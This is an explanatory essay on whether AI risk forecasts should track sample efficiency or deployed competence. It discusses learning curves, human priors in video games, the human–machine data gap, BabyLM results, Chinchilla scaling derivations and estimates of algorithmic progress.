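# Should AI risk forecasts track sample efficiency or deployed competence?

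## The two variables and why they can come apart

Forecasters of AI risk try to predict when AI systems will be able to do things that could cause great harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping a novice make a biological weapon, or running AI research without human researchers. They could track *deployed competence*, which is what a system can do when people use it with its tools and prompts, regardless of how it gained the ability. Or they could track *sample efficiency*, which is how little data or experience a system needs to reach a given level of performance on a task.

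In people, sample efficiency and competence usually go together, since a student who picks up chemistry quickly tends to end up good at it. The link is weaker in machines, because a system that learns slowly can still become very good at something if its developers have enough data and computing power.

### How current systems learn

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts these weights.

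Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts this stage at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

In reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, a language model makes many complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, and training makes the kind of output that earned a reward more likely. In mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

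A model learns in context when it gets better at a task from material in its current input, such as a worked example, the manual for an unfamiliar tool, or a record of its own earlier attempts. Its weights don't change. Performance can depend heavily on that material. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model solved 76.4% of 749 software-engineering tasks with a record of earlier attempts in its input and 5.3% without one.

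Test-time training changes a model's weights while the model is in use, using data from the task at hand. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that starts untrained at test time and trains on the example pairs of the puzzles it must solve, without seeing the test answers.

Continual learning requires more than either, because a system would have to accumulate skills over weeks or months of use without losing old ones. Current models can at least improve with practice. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names three recent models that got substantially better over ten playthroughs of a board game.

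### Sample efficiency as a distance along a curve

A learning curve plots how well a learner performs against how much it has learned from. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) reviews curves with training set size on the horizontal axis and performance on examples outside that set on the vertical axis. P(n, π) is the performance of a learner that has seen n samples and started from a prior π, meaning whatever it assumed or knew before it met the task. Its sample efficiency is the smallest n at which P(n, π) reaches a chosen level, which is a horizontal distance on the plot. Its deployed competence is the height of the curve at the n its developers supplied, plus whatever tools and prompts add.

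The chosen performance level matters because two learning curves can cross. A learner that needs less data than another to reach a mediocre standard may need far more to reach an excellent one. Viering and Loog found no universal shape for these curves. Many follow a power law or an exponential, and some learners get worse with more data. A claim that one system is "more sample-efficient" than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the performance level.

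Novikov (2026) points out in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* that machine-learning researchers use the name "learning curve" for plots with the number of samples, the number of training iterations or the amount of computation on the horizontal axis. Plots against computation show *compute efficiency*, which is how little computation a system needs to reach a given level of performance. An engineering change that halves the arithmetic per token doubles compute efficiency but leaves sample efficiency unchanged. Reports of "algorithmic progress" can refer to gains in either.

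The prior can matter as much as the number of samples. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that pretraining a network on a related task lets it learn a new one from fewer samples, and that people learn quickly partly because they always start with some prior knowledge. The essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* calls sample efficiency poorly defined until someone specifies the priors.

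Its best evidence is a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who removed the cues that human players rely on from a simple platform video game. They drew meaningful objects as plain blocks, disguised which ladders and surfaces a player could use, and turned gravity sideways. When they masked the main object cues together, the time people took to finish rose from under two minutes to over twenty, and their exploration became close to random. A reinforcement-learning agent, tested on a smaller related game, did about as well as before when the experimenters removed most of the same kinds of cue, because it had never used them.

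So much of human speed in that game came from knowledge about keys, ladders and monsters, and comparing a person with an untrained network partly measures that knowledge. The experiment does not show that prior knowledge explains the whole human advantage, which by most measures is several orders of magnitude. Even in the most heavily disguised version, players still had their intuitions about space, objects and cause.

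### Three things that go by the name of "sample"

People count at least three different things as samples, and much of the disagreement about efficiency comes from mixing them.

Training tokens are the natural unit for pretraining. People who compare a child's exposure to words with a language model's training corpus count tokens or words.

The natural unit for reinforcement learning is an interaction with a real environment, but what counts as one interaction varies. Gou and colleagues count each complete attempt at a task as one sample. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test built from unfamiliar games without instructions, counts each move and leaves out any reasoning the system does between moves. If a system won a game on its first attempt in 300 moves, that would be one sample by Gou and colleagues' count and 300 by *ARC-AGI-3*'s.

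The older ARC puzzles limit the number of examples given within a task. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

A system can use few samples by one of these counts and many by another. A language model that picks up an invented notation from a single example has used one sample within the task, but it trained on trillions of tokens beforehand. World models, learned simulators in which an agent can plan or practise, widen the difference. A commenter on *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* imagines a variant of AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, that needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and played the rest of its 40 million training games "in its head". The commenter would still want to know about the 40 million, which seems right for a comparison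 with human learning.

The count that matters for a forecast is the count of whatever is scarce. Failed attempts at a coding exercise use only computation, so a developer can run millions of them. Gou and colleagues contrast this with a proposed battery material, which a laboratory may have to synthesise and measure to learn whether it is any good, so the number of real trials determines how fast work can proceed.

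### Deployed competence as a height

Competence is simpler to measure in principle, because evaluators can give the system tasks and record which ones it completes. The UK's AI Security Institute tracks danger largely this way. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models in 2023 could manage cybersecurity tasks suited to someone with less than a year of experience, and in 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically require ten years or more.

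Another common measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) traces its rise from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Neither measure accounts for how much data the system used to reach its level of competence.

Deployed competence is a property of the whole AI system. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an AI model, such as GPT-5, from an AI system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with an interface, web access and other software. Better surrounding software, or more computing time per answer, can therefore raise competence without further training. Competence is also hard to measure. Results on tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world, a problem Bengio and colleagues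 call the "evaluation gap", so forecasters who track competence usually rely on a proxy for it.

### A toy case

Suppose two systems are learning to detect a type of bank fraud. One needs 10 examples and the other needs 1,000,000. A bank with ten million labelled examples can train either system, and the two will perform equally well in tests. A bank with only 100 examples can train only the system that needs 10.

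Suppose each system's performance follows the exponential curve 1 − e^(−n/τ), and the number of examples it "needs" is the number at which it reaches 95%. With 100 records, the fast learner is practically perfect and the slow one scores 0.03%. With 100,000 records, the slow learner scores about 26%, and with ten million, their scores are indistinguishable.

Training on the million examples is mostly a one-off expense, so a model that learns slowly can still be profitable. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines a person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train such a person, but a company will pay to train such a model because it can spread the cost over billions of sessions.

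Most real work mixes common situations with rare ones, and here a good average can hide the difference between the two learners. Novikov defines the level of learning as the probability that the next situation is one the learner has already mastered. If situation k comes up with probability pₖ, each encounter with it brings mastery with probability w, and the learner forgets nothing, then after t encounters the level is

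L(t) = 1 − Σ pₖ(1 − w·pₖ)^t.

Suppose 99 common situations each make up 1% of the work, and 10,000 rare ones each come up once in a million encounters. A fast learner masters a situation the first time it meets it (w = 1), while a slow learner has a one-in-a-thousand chance of mastering it at each encounter (w = 0.001). After a million encounters, the fast learner can handle 99.6% of the work and the slow learner 99.0%. Of the rare situations alone, the fast learner can handle 63% and the slow learner 0.1%.

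The model is crude because, as Novikov acknowledges, it has no transfer of skill between situations, whereas real networks carry over some skill from common cases to rare ones. But it shows how a test that samples tasks by how often they occur could give two very different learners similar scores. Novikov also argues that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on how often the various situations occur, and only secondarily on the learner. If so, a forecaster who sees competence climbing cannot tell from the curve's shape whether the learning algorithm improved or the developers found more data.

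### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The computer scientist François Chollet based his definition of intelligence on this distinction in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills across a range of tasks, after accounting for its priors (built-in knowledge), its experience and how far the tasks differ from those it has met before. Skill alone earns little credit under this definition, and a system scores well if it reaches a given skill with little built-in knowledge and little practice, on tasks very different from those it has met.

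ARC Prize, the organisation that Chollet co-founded to run the ARC puzzles, explains that without these allowances developers can "buy" skill with unlimited data or built-in knowledge. The slow learner at the bank is an example, because it got its skill from ten million records.

The rival tradition defines intelligence by what a system can do. On this view, artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with the breadth of a human mind, is a system that can automate most economically valuable work. ARC Prize agrees that this is a useful goal but rejects it as a measure of intelligence, and reserves the term AGI for a system that learns as efficiently as people do. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) likes Chollet's idea but doubts that something as broad as intelligence comes down to how efficiently a system acquires skills. The speaker accepts that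 this efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence.

A forecaster doesn't need to settle what "intelligence" means. There is a strong reason to track competence, because a network intrusion does the same damage whether the system behind it learned from ten examples or a million. Sample efficiency, Chollet's quantity, is also useful because it predicts how a system will perform where nobody has collected the data, which a competence score does not show.

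### The forecasting question

The choice depends on whether developers can get enough data for the tasks that would make AI dangerous and, where they can't, whether competence at other tasks will produce the efficient learner they lack. The simplest answer is to track what systems can do, as AISI does, because that is where harm comes from. ARC Prize Foundation gives a reason to track efficiency instead, arguing that today's reasoning models succeed only where they have ample knowledge of a field and their answers can be checked exactly. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a sequence in which AI that still learns inefficiently matches humans at AI research, then discovers an efficient learning algorithm during a software intelligence explosion, when AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace on a roughly fixed stock of chips.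 Sceptics reply that the relevant records do not exist for many activities, so even an efficient learner would have to learn them through practice. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes most of the gap to priors, model size and unused computation, which would mean that developers could improve efficiency by spending more.

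## How far machine learning lags human learning

A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million words by adulthood. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares that with the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens that developers use to train the leading language models, and estimates that the difference is close to a million-fold.

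Only the top of his range gives a ratio of a million. The low end, ten trillion tokens, is 50,000 times 200 million. Open models with published training totals fall towards that end, from about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 to 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 56,000 to 150,000 times a person's total. The human figure is also uncertain. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate that children meet 2 to 7 million words a year, or 36 to 126 million by age 18, which would raise the ratio to between 90,000 and 830,000. The raw gap in words is therefore around five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000.

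### Driving and StarCraft

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel argues that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training data, even if all sixteen years of the teenager's earlier physical experience are counted.

A June 2026 essay that tries to explain away the gap reports about 200 million miles on public roads for Waymo's driverless cars, and ten billion for Tesla owners using the company's supervised driving software. At an average of 30 miles an hour, ten billion miles is 330 million hours, about 3,600 times the 93,000 hours that a sixteen-year-old has spent awake. Waymo's road miles come to only about 70 times the teenager's waking hours, although the company also trains its software on billions of simulated miles. So Patel's figure fits Tesla, but fits Waymo only if simulated driving counts. Mileage is also a loose measure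 of training data, because a company need not train on every mile its cars drive.

The StarCraft comparison shows a larger gap. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the Grandmaster league in the strategy game StarCraft II after learning from 971,000 human games (about 18 years of play) and then playing against versions of itself for about 13,300 years of game time. DeepMind did not publish the second figure, which is the essay's calculation from 44 days of training on twelve parallel setups, or about 1,100 years per setup. A person can become competitive at the game in well under a year, but that is a lower standard than Grandmaster, so the comparison overstates the gap by some unknown amount.

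### Evolution as pretraining

A common objection to all these figures is that human learning began with evolution, which shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. On this view, a language model's trillions of tokens only make up for that head start.

Patel replies that the genome is too small. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four letters, or two bits, so it holds about 750 megabytes, and only 1–2% of it codes for proteins. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. The gap is even larger for the brain, which has something like 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. That leaves one bit of genome for every 25,000 synapses, even if the genome described nothing else in the body, so evolution cannot have stored the connection strengths. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, the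 measures of error that learning tries to reduce, while the brain learns its connection strengths within a lifetime.

This rules out an inherited table of weights, but not a powerful inherited prior. A few lines of code can save a network a great deal of learning. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same small pattern detector at every position in an image, so they don't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner. The genome has room for many such rules, and for drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity that direct what a child learns about. The essay acknowledges that answering "evolution" leaves the question open until someone says what the genome encodes.

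Another of Patel's replies is harder to answer. If pretraining is the machine's equivalent of evolution, a pretrained model should learn new skills with about as little instruction as an educated adult needs. But AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill they want a model to have, whereas a programmer does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. The main counter-evidence is that pretrained models can learn an unfamiliar notation or programming interface from material in their input, and learning this way is arguably the fairer comparison with an adult learner.

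### What the senses add

Word counts leave out the rest of what a child sees, hears and touches. In 2024 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, estimated that a child's two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second, deliver about 1.15 million gigabytes in the 16,000 waking hours before age four. A text corpus of ten trillion tokens, at two bytes each, holds about 20,000 gigabytes. By this count, a four-year-old has taken in about 57 times as much data as a language model trained on that corpus.

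The essay's author redid the sum for a twelve-year-old and changed three of the inputs:

- Measurements of guinea-pig retinas, which Koch and colleagues published in 2006, suggest about 10 bits a second per fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure.
- The two eyes see nearly the same scene, so the second eye adds only about a fifth.
- The largest open text corpora have grown to about 40 trillion tokens, each with perhaps four bits of real information.

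Over 200 million waking seconds, the child receives about 2.4 quadrillion bits through the eyes, which is still about 15 times the 160 trillion bits in the corpus. Hearing, touch and the other senses might double the child's total.

If these are the right units, there is no data gap to explain. But Patel also has an estimate that includes the senses, of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which is hundreds of times less than a training corpus. At four bits per token, the essay's figure would be 600 trillion tokens. The two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand or more because there is no agreed way to convert sight into tokens. The signal from the eye to the brain changes little from one moment to the next, and the estimate depends mostly on how much of that repetition one discounts.

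Patel points out that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the same point about the intelligence of people who are both deaf and blind, and estimates from memory that vision supplies more than 99% of the data reaching the brain. If that is right, a child born blind gets less than a hundredth of a sighted child's sensory data but learns about as well, except at tasks that need sight. In that case, the volume of sensory data can't be what makes people efficient learners.

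A narrower version of the argument remains plausible. A modest amount of bodily experience, such as touch, may be enough to teach a child about objects, space and cause, and the child can then attach words to concepts they already have. A model trained only on text has to reconstruct those concepts from patterns in which words appear together. On this account, the senses matter because of what they teach, and the number of bits they supply is a poor measure of that.

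### What players know before they start

The platform-game experiment described earlier is still the best measurement of how much prior knowledge helps people. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) gave each version of the game to a different group of 120 people, without telling them that the goal was to fetch a key and reach a door. Every version had the same structure and shortest route.

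| What the version changed | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 |
| Gravity pulled sideways | about 3 |
| Arrow keys worked in reverse | about 3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Plain blocks replaced recognisable objects | 4.3 |
| Background texture hid which surfaces were usable | 4.7 |
| Objects had misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 |
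| Platforms and ladders no longer looked alike | 7.6 |
| Decoy blocks hid where the objects were | 7.7 |
| All the cues about objects were hidden together | 20 |

The most general knowledge helped players most. They coped fairly well without knowing what a key or a spike was, but did much worse when they couldn't tell which spots on the screen were worth visiting. Dubey and colleagues note that infants have a basic notion of objects by about two months and learn to recognise particular kinds of object much later, so the priors that people acquire first helped the players most.

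The smaller game that the reinforcement-learning agent played allows a rough estimate of how much of the human advantage came from these cues. People finished the ordinary version in about 3,000 key presses and a version with disguised objects in about 6,500. The agent, which received a bonus for exploring, took about 4 million for each, so the disguise cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. In the larger game, hiding all the object cues slowed people down elevenfold. If the same slowdown applied to the smaller game, the agent would still need about 120 times as many actions as people. By this estimate, visual knowledge of objects accounts for about one of the three orders of magnitude in the human advantage.

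That probably underestimates how much priors matter. Many players gave up on the hardest version before finishing, so the 20-minute average leaves out many who struggled. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they found the game extremely hard themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. The agent also had a prior. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked similar, which the researchers attributed to its convolutional network.

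Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In a simple game with a visible princess and hidden rewards, people went straight to the princess, which ended the game, while an agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Models with a child's word count

Researchers can also test the gap directly by training a language model on about as many words as a child gets, as in the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023. The current edition limits the training text to 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

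The models do best on grammar. The usual test, BLiMP, measures how often a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one that differs in a single point, so guessing would score 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the strongest entries from several years. The best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while individual adults score about 90%. Children reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

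The gap is wider for harder constructions. On a test of the rarer patterns that linguists use to argue for innate grammar, a standard model trained on 10 million words scored 65%. Models trained on either 10 million or 50 million words did little better than chance at forming questions. Bazin and colleagues also point out that models can go through their text up to ten times under current rules, while a child hears each sentence once.

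Outside grammar, the results are much weaker. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2026) reports the public leaderboard for the 10-million-word track as of 8 September 2026. The leading entries scored between 36 and 41 on everyday physical reasoning, where guessing would give 37.5. They scored between 17 and 29 on tracking where objects are after someone moves them, which five-year-olds can do when they watch someone move a toy from one box to another. The previous year's version of that test offered five possible answers, so guessing would have given 20.

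The results from the 100-million-word track are better but uneven. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) found that some models came close to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, although Meta trained Llama on trillions of tokens. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, these models remained below both Llama and people. They were also much worse than children at grasping what a speaker implies, and they did not reliably learn from examples in their input. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism for learning from such examples appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly nine to nineteen times a person's 200 million words.

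These results show that the gap between machine and human learning depends on the skill. The five-orders-of-magnitude figure compares learners at different levels, since a leading model ends up knowing far more law, chemistry and programming than any one person. A model needs far fewer than trillions of tokens to learn basic grammar, where models and people reach similar levels. But in tracking objects or drawing inferences, a model trained on 100 million words of text is still well behind a child who has heard the same number of words.

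Better teaching doesn't seem to explain the child's advantage. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on 4.3 million words of transcribed conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Putting simple sentences first, as parents tend to, brought no consistent gain. Pictures have not helped so far either. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry combining images with text beat the organisers' baseline models. The only such entry in 2025 also fell short. But captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a child's experience, and the organisers suspect the ready-made image encodings they supplied held the models back.

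### What scale alone can buy

BabyLM models are tiny compared with a brain, and larger models need less data to reach a given level of performance, so size might explain the gap. Patel describes this explanation but rejects it. It assumes that a synapse is worth about one parameter (one adjustable number in a network). The brain would then have 100 trillion parameters against perhaps 5 trillion in a leading model, and a twentyfold increase in size might bring human-like efficiency.

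The standard way to test this is the Chinchilla scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted one formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite model, and B/D^β is the loss added by having finite data.

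Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget must trade model size against data. At the best split, making the model 1% larger and the data 1% smaller leaves the loss unchanged. The first change lowers the size penalty by α% of its value and the second raises the data penalty by β% of its value, so

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β.

The size penalty is therefore β/α times the data penalty, and the total above the floor is

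L − E = (1 + β/α)·B/D^β.

Now let the model have unlimited parameters. The size penalty disappears, and the model can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data D′, where

L − E = B/D′^β.

Setting the two expressions equal gives the saving:

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

A and B cancel, so the saving is the same at every scale. With the original constants, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, it is a factor of 8.5.

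Those constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected values, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, give a saving of 7.1. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the broader recommendation, to increase model size and data in equal proportion, under a range of changes to the analysis.

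Patel rounds the reduction in data to a factor of about 10, and concludes that even an infinitely large model of the current kind would close about one order of magnitude of a gap he puts at three to six. A model of realistic size would close less. Going from 5 trillion to 100 trillion parameters cuts the data requirement by a factor of a little over four. The limit of one order of magnitude holds even if a synapse is equivalent to ten or a hundred parameters, as some studies of single neurons suggest, because it already assumes infinitely many parameters.

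With the law's corrected constants, a brain-sized network of 150 trillion parameters, trained on a person's 200 million words, would predict text about as well as a 73-million-parameter model trained on 1.9 billion tokens. That smaller model has fewer parameters than the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2. So if the law holds at that scale, making a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, as large as a brain would not make it learn as much from the same words as a person does.

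There are several reasons to be careful with that conclusion. One is that the derivation assumes a model with the ideal balance of size and data, but developers often train small models on far more text than that because small models are cheaper to run. Larger models could therefore save more data than it suggests. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the law implies that unlimited parameters would cut the data requirement by between 80 and 170 times, depending on the constants. Even a 170-fold saving would leave a requirement of about 90 billion tokens, more than 300 times a person's total. Model size may also matter for cars. The essay's author calculates that Tesla's current onboard computer can hold about 32 billion parameters, thousands of times fewer than the brain has synapses, and suspects that this limit explains much of the mileage.

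The brain also lies far outside the range of the experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues' models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The brain has several hundred thousand synapses for every word a person meets by adulthood. The formula worked worst for models with very little data for their size. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five such runs, with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because it did not fit them. Those runs had losses up to 70% higher than models with similar computing budgets. If anything, that suggests very large models do worse on scarce data than the formula predicts.

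The form of the law may also be wrong at such extremes. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that model size and data interact, where the Chinchilla law simply adds their effects. They raise the sum of the two penalties to a power k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

This predicts the lopsided cases better, but the brain-size argument still fails, because the best split between size and data meets the same condition as before and k drops out when the two losses are set equal. The formula for the saving is the same except for its constants. Videau and colleagues' main fits give savings between 2.6 and 8.6.

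A more basic objection is that loss may be the wrong thing to compare. One commenter on Dwarkesh Patel's site points out that people would do much worse than language models at predicting the next token, so the human brain doesn't reach the loss in question. Another argues that a small drop in loss could produce a large jump in some skill, including the skill of learning new tasks from few examples. The law can't settle that because it gives the amount of text a model needs to reach a given loss in pretraining, and doesn't directly predict how many examples the finished model will need to learn something new. It also describes one family of networks trained in one way, so it doesn't limit what a different learning algorithm could do.

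### How much of the gap is left

Patel estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than current models and concludes that they are "on a different scaling curve altogether". The derivation supports him on how little scale explains. Models learn from five orders of magnitude more words than people do, and size can account for only one or two of those.

The essay argues that most of the gap disappears once the comparisons are fair, and that familiar methods such as world models, replay of past experience and synthetic data can close most of the rest. It gives no overall figure for what remains. The experiments on priors support part of this view, but the essay also relies partly on the volume of sensory data, and the evidence from blind and deaf people counts against that argument.

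Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of practice with the driving of a car company's entire fleet, but he still sees a large gap after accounting for the teenager's earlier experience. A developer could give a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, followed by 30 hours in a car. Byrnes says no known algorithm would then be able to drive. If one existed, he argues, someone would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

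The essay differs on how far away such a system is, giving 60% odds that a much larger version of an existing game-playing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current onboard computer. Two years of driving is several hundred times as much practice as a teenager gets, but much less than the sixteen years a teenager has lived before learning to drive.

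## Whether pretraining has become more sample-efficient

Developers need far less computation than they once did to train a model of a given quality. Forecasters often cite this trend as "algorithmic progress", but it doesn't by itself show that models are learning from less data. The best-known trend lines measure arithmetic operations, and a developer can use fewer operations while training on more text.

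Under the Chinchilla law, a change in training can improve compute efficiency while reducing sample efficiency. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. With its corrected constants, the law predicts that a model with 41 billion parameters, trained on 780 billion tokens, would reach the same loss with about 1.6 times less computation but 2.6 times as much text.

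A true sample-efficiency trend would hold the text fixed. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) sets out the terms of such a comparison. A training run that makes N_E passes, or epochs, over U unique tokens processes D = U·N_E tokens in total. The experimenter fixes U, the kind of text and the evaluation, then tunes everything else with no limit on computation. If a new recipe reaches the same loss with U unique tokens as an old recipe does with U′, the new recipe is U′/U times as data-efficient. None of the well-known trend lines makes this comparison.

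### The eight-month halving

The most quoted estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same few texts. It estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this gives a 22,000-fold reduction, but the dataset contains no direct evidence of even a 10,000-fold reduction.

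Their method does include a term for data. They took the Chinchilla law, dropped the constant floor, and let both remaining penalties shrink over time:

L = (A/N^α)·e^(−at) + (B/D^β)·e^(−bt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. A positive b means that the same number of tokens improves a model more each year, so "effective data" doubles every (β/b)·ln 2 years. The preferred fit has β = 0.030 and b = 0.038, which gives a doubling time of under seven months. In the same fit, a, the equivalent rate for parameters, is almost zero. Taken literally, this fit implies that nearly all algorithmic progress was progress in sample efficiency.

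The data can't support that reading, because the estimates of a and b trade off against each other and only their combined effect on computation is statistically significant. The training text also changed over the period. Many early models trained only on the benchmark's training portion, while later ones trained on large web collections. Ho and colleagues say their method cannot separate the effect of better text from that of better use of text.

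Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain. They replaced individual components of a small modern transformer with older versions and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM (the recurrent network that transformers replaced), reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions gives 21.7, so combining the results of single-component experiments overstates progress. Including published estimates for three things they did not test (mixture-of-experts designs, better datasets and better tokenizers) brought the total to about 76-fold.

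Most of the remaining gain depends on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. The advantage reaches 352-fold when extrapolated to a 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations. The move to Chinchilla's balance of size and data contributes a further factor of 3.7, and all other changes contribute 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The transformer and the Chinchilla balance, the two scale-dependent changes, account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The 352-fold estimate is uncertain because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters.

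Measured progress can therefore continue when nobody is improving the algorithm. Suppose developers adopt a mixture-of-experts transformer, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, and then only make it bigger. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency would grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stay constant at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

Newer estimates use benchmark scores instead of loss, but they still count computation. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning. It finds that matching a given score took 7.5 times less training computation in late 2024 than in early 2023. The paper calculates computation as six times parameters times tokens, so a model with half the parameters and twice the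 data has the same computation figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale, and finds algorithmic gains somewhat higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

### Better text or better models

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han ran an experiment to separate the effect of training text from the effect of model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one open model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public corpus, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained recipes on corpora from different years, including all 49 pairings at one training budget. Every run used the same tokenizer and context length. Because losses on different corpora aren't comparable, they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks.

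At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 text to the best 2025 text reduced the computation needed 12.0-fold, while switching from the 2019 model recipe to the 2025 one reduced it 3.7-fold. These reductions average 1.51-fold a year from data and 1.24-fold a year from models.

Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a corpus effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. The compute figures fit that description less well. Changing both the recipe and the text gave a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 44-fold. Better text seems to achieve some of the same improvement as a better recipe.

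Whether the 12-fold gain counts as sample efficiency depends on whether we count the tokens a model trains on or the raw text they were selected from. A model that trains on cleaner text may need fewer tokens, but the learner is the same, and someone had to collect and discard a lot of raw text to produce the cleaner text. Nearly all the newer collections are selections from the same web crawl. Patel and Han call this "consumption of a finite stock".

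They think model research mattered mainly because it made much larger training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable, running out of memory or becoming too slow. A 10¹⁹-operation experiment can't show that benefit, because it is about a millionth of the size of a 2024 frontier run. Clean data may also help large models less, because they have spare capacity for mediocre text.

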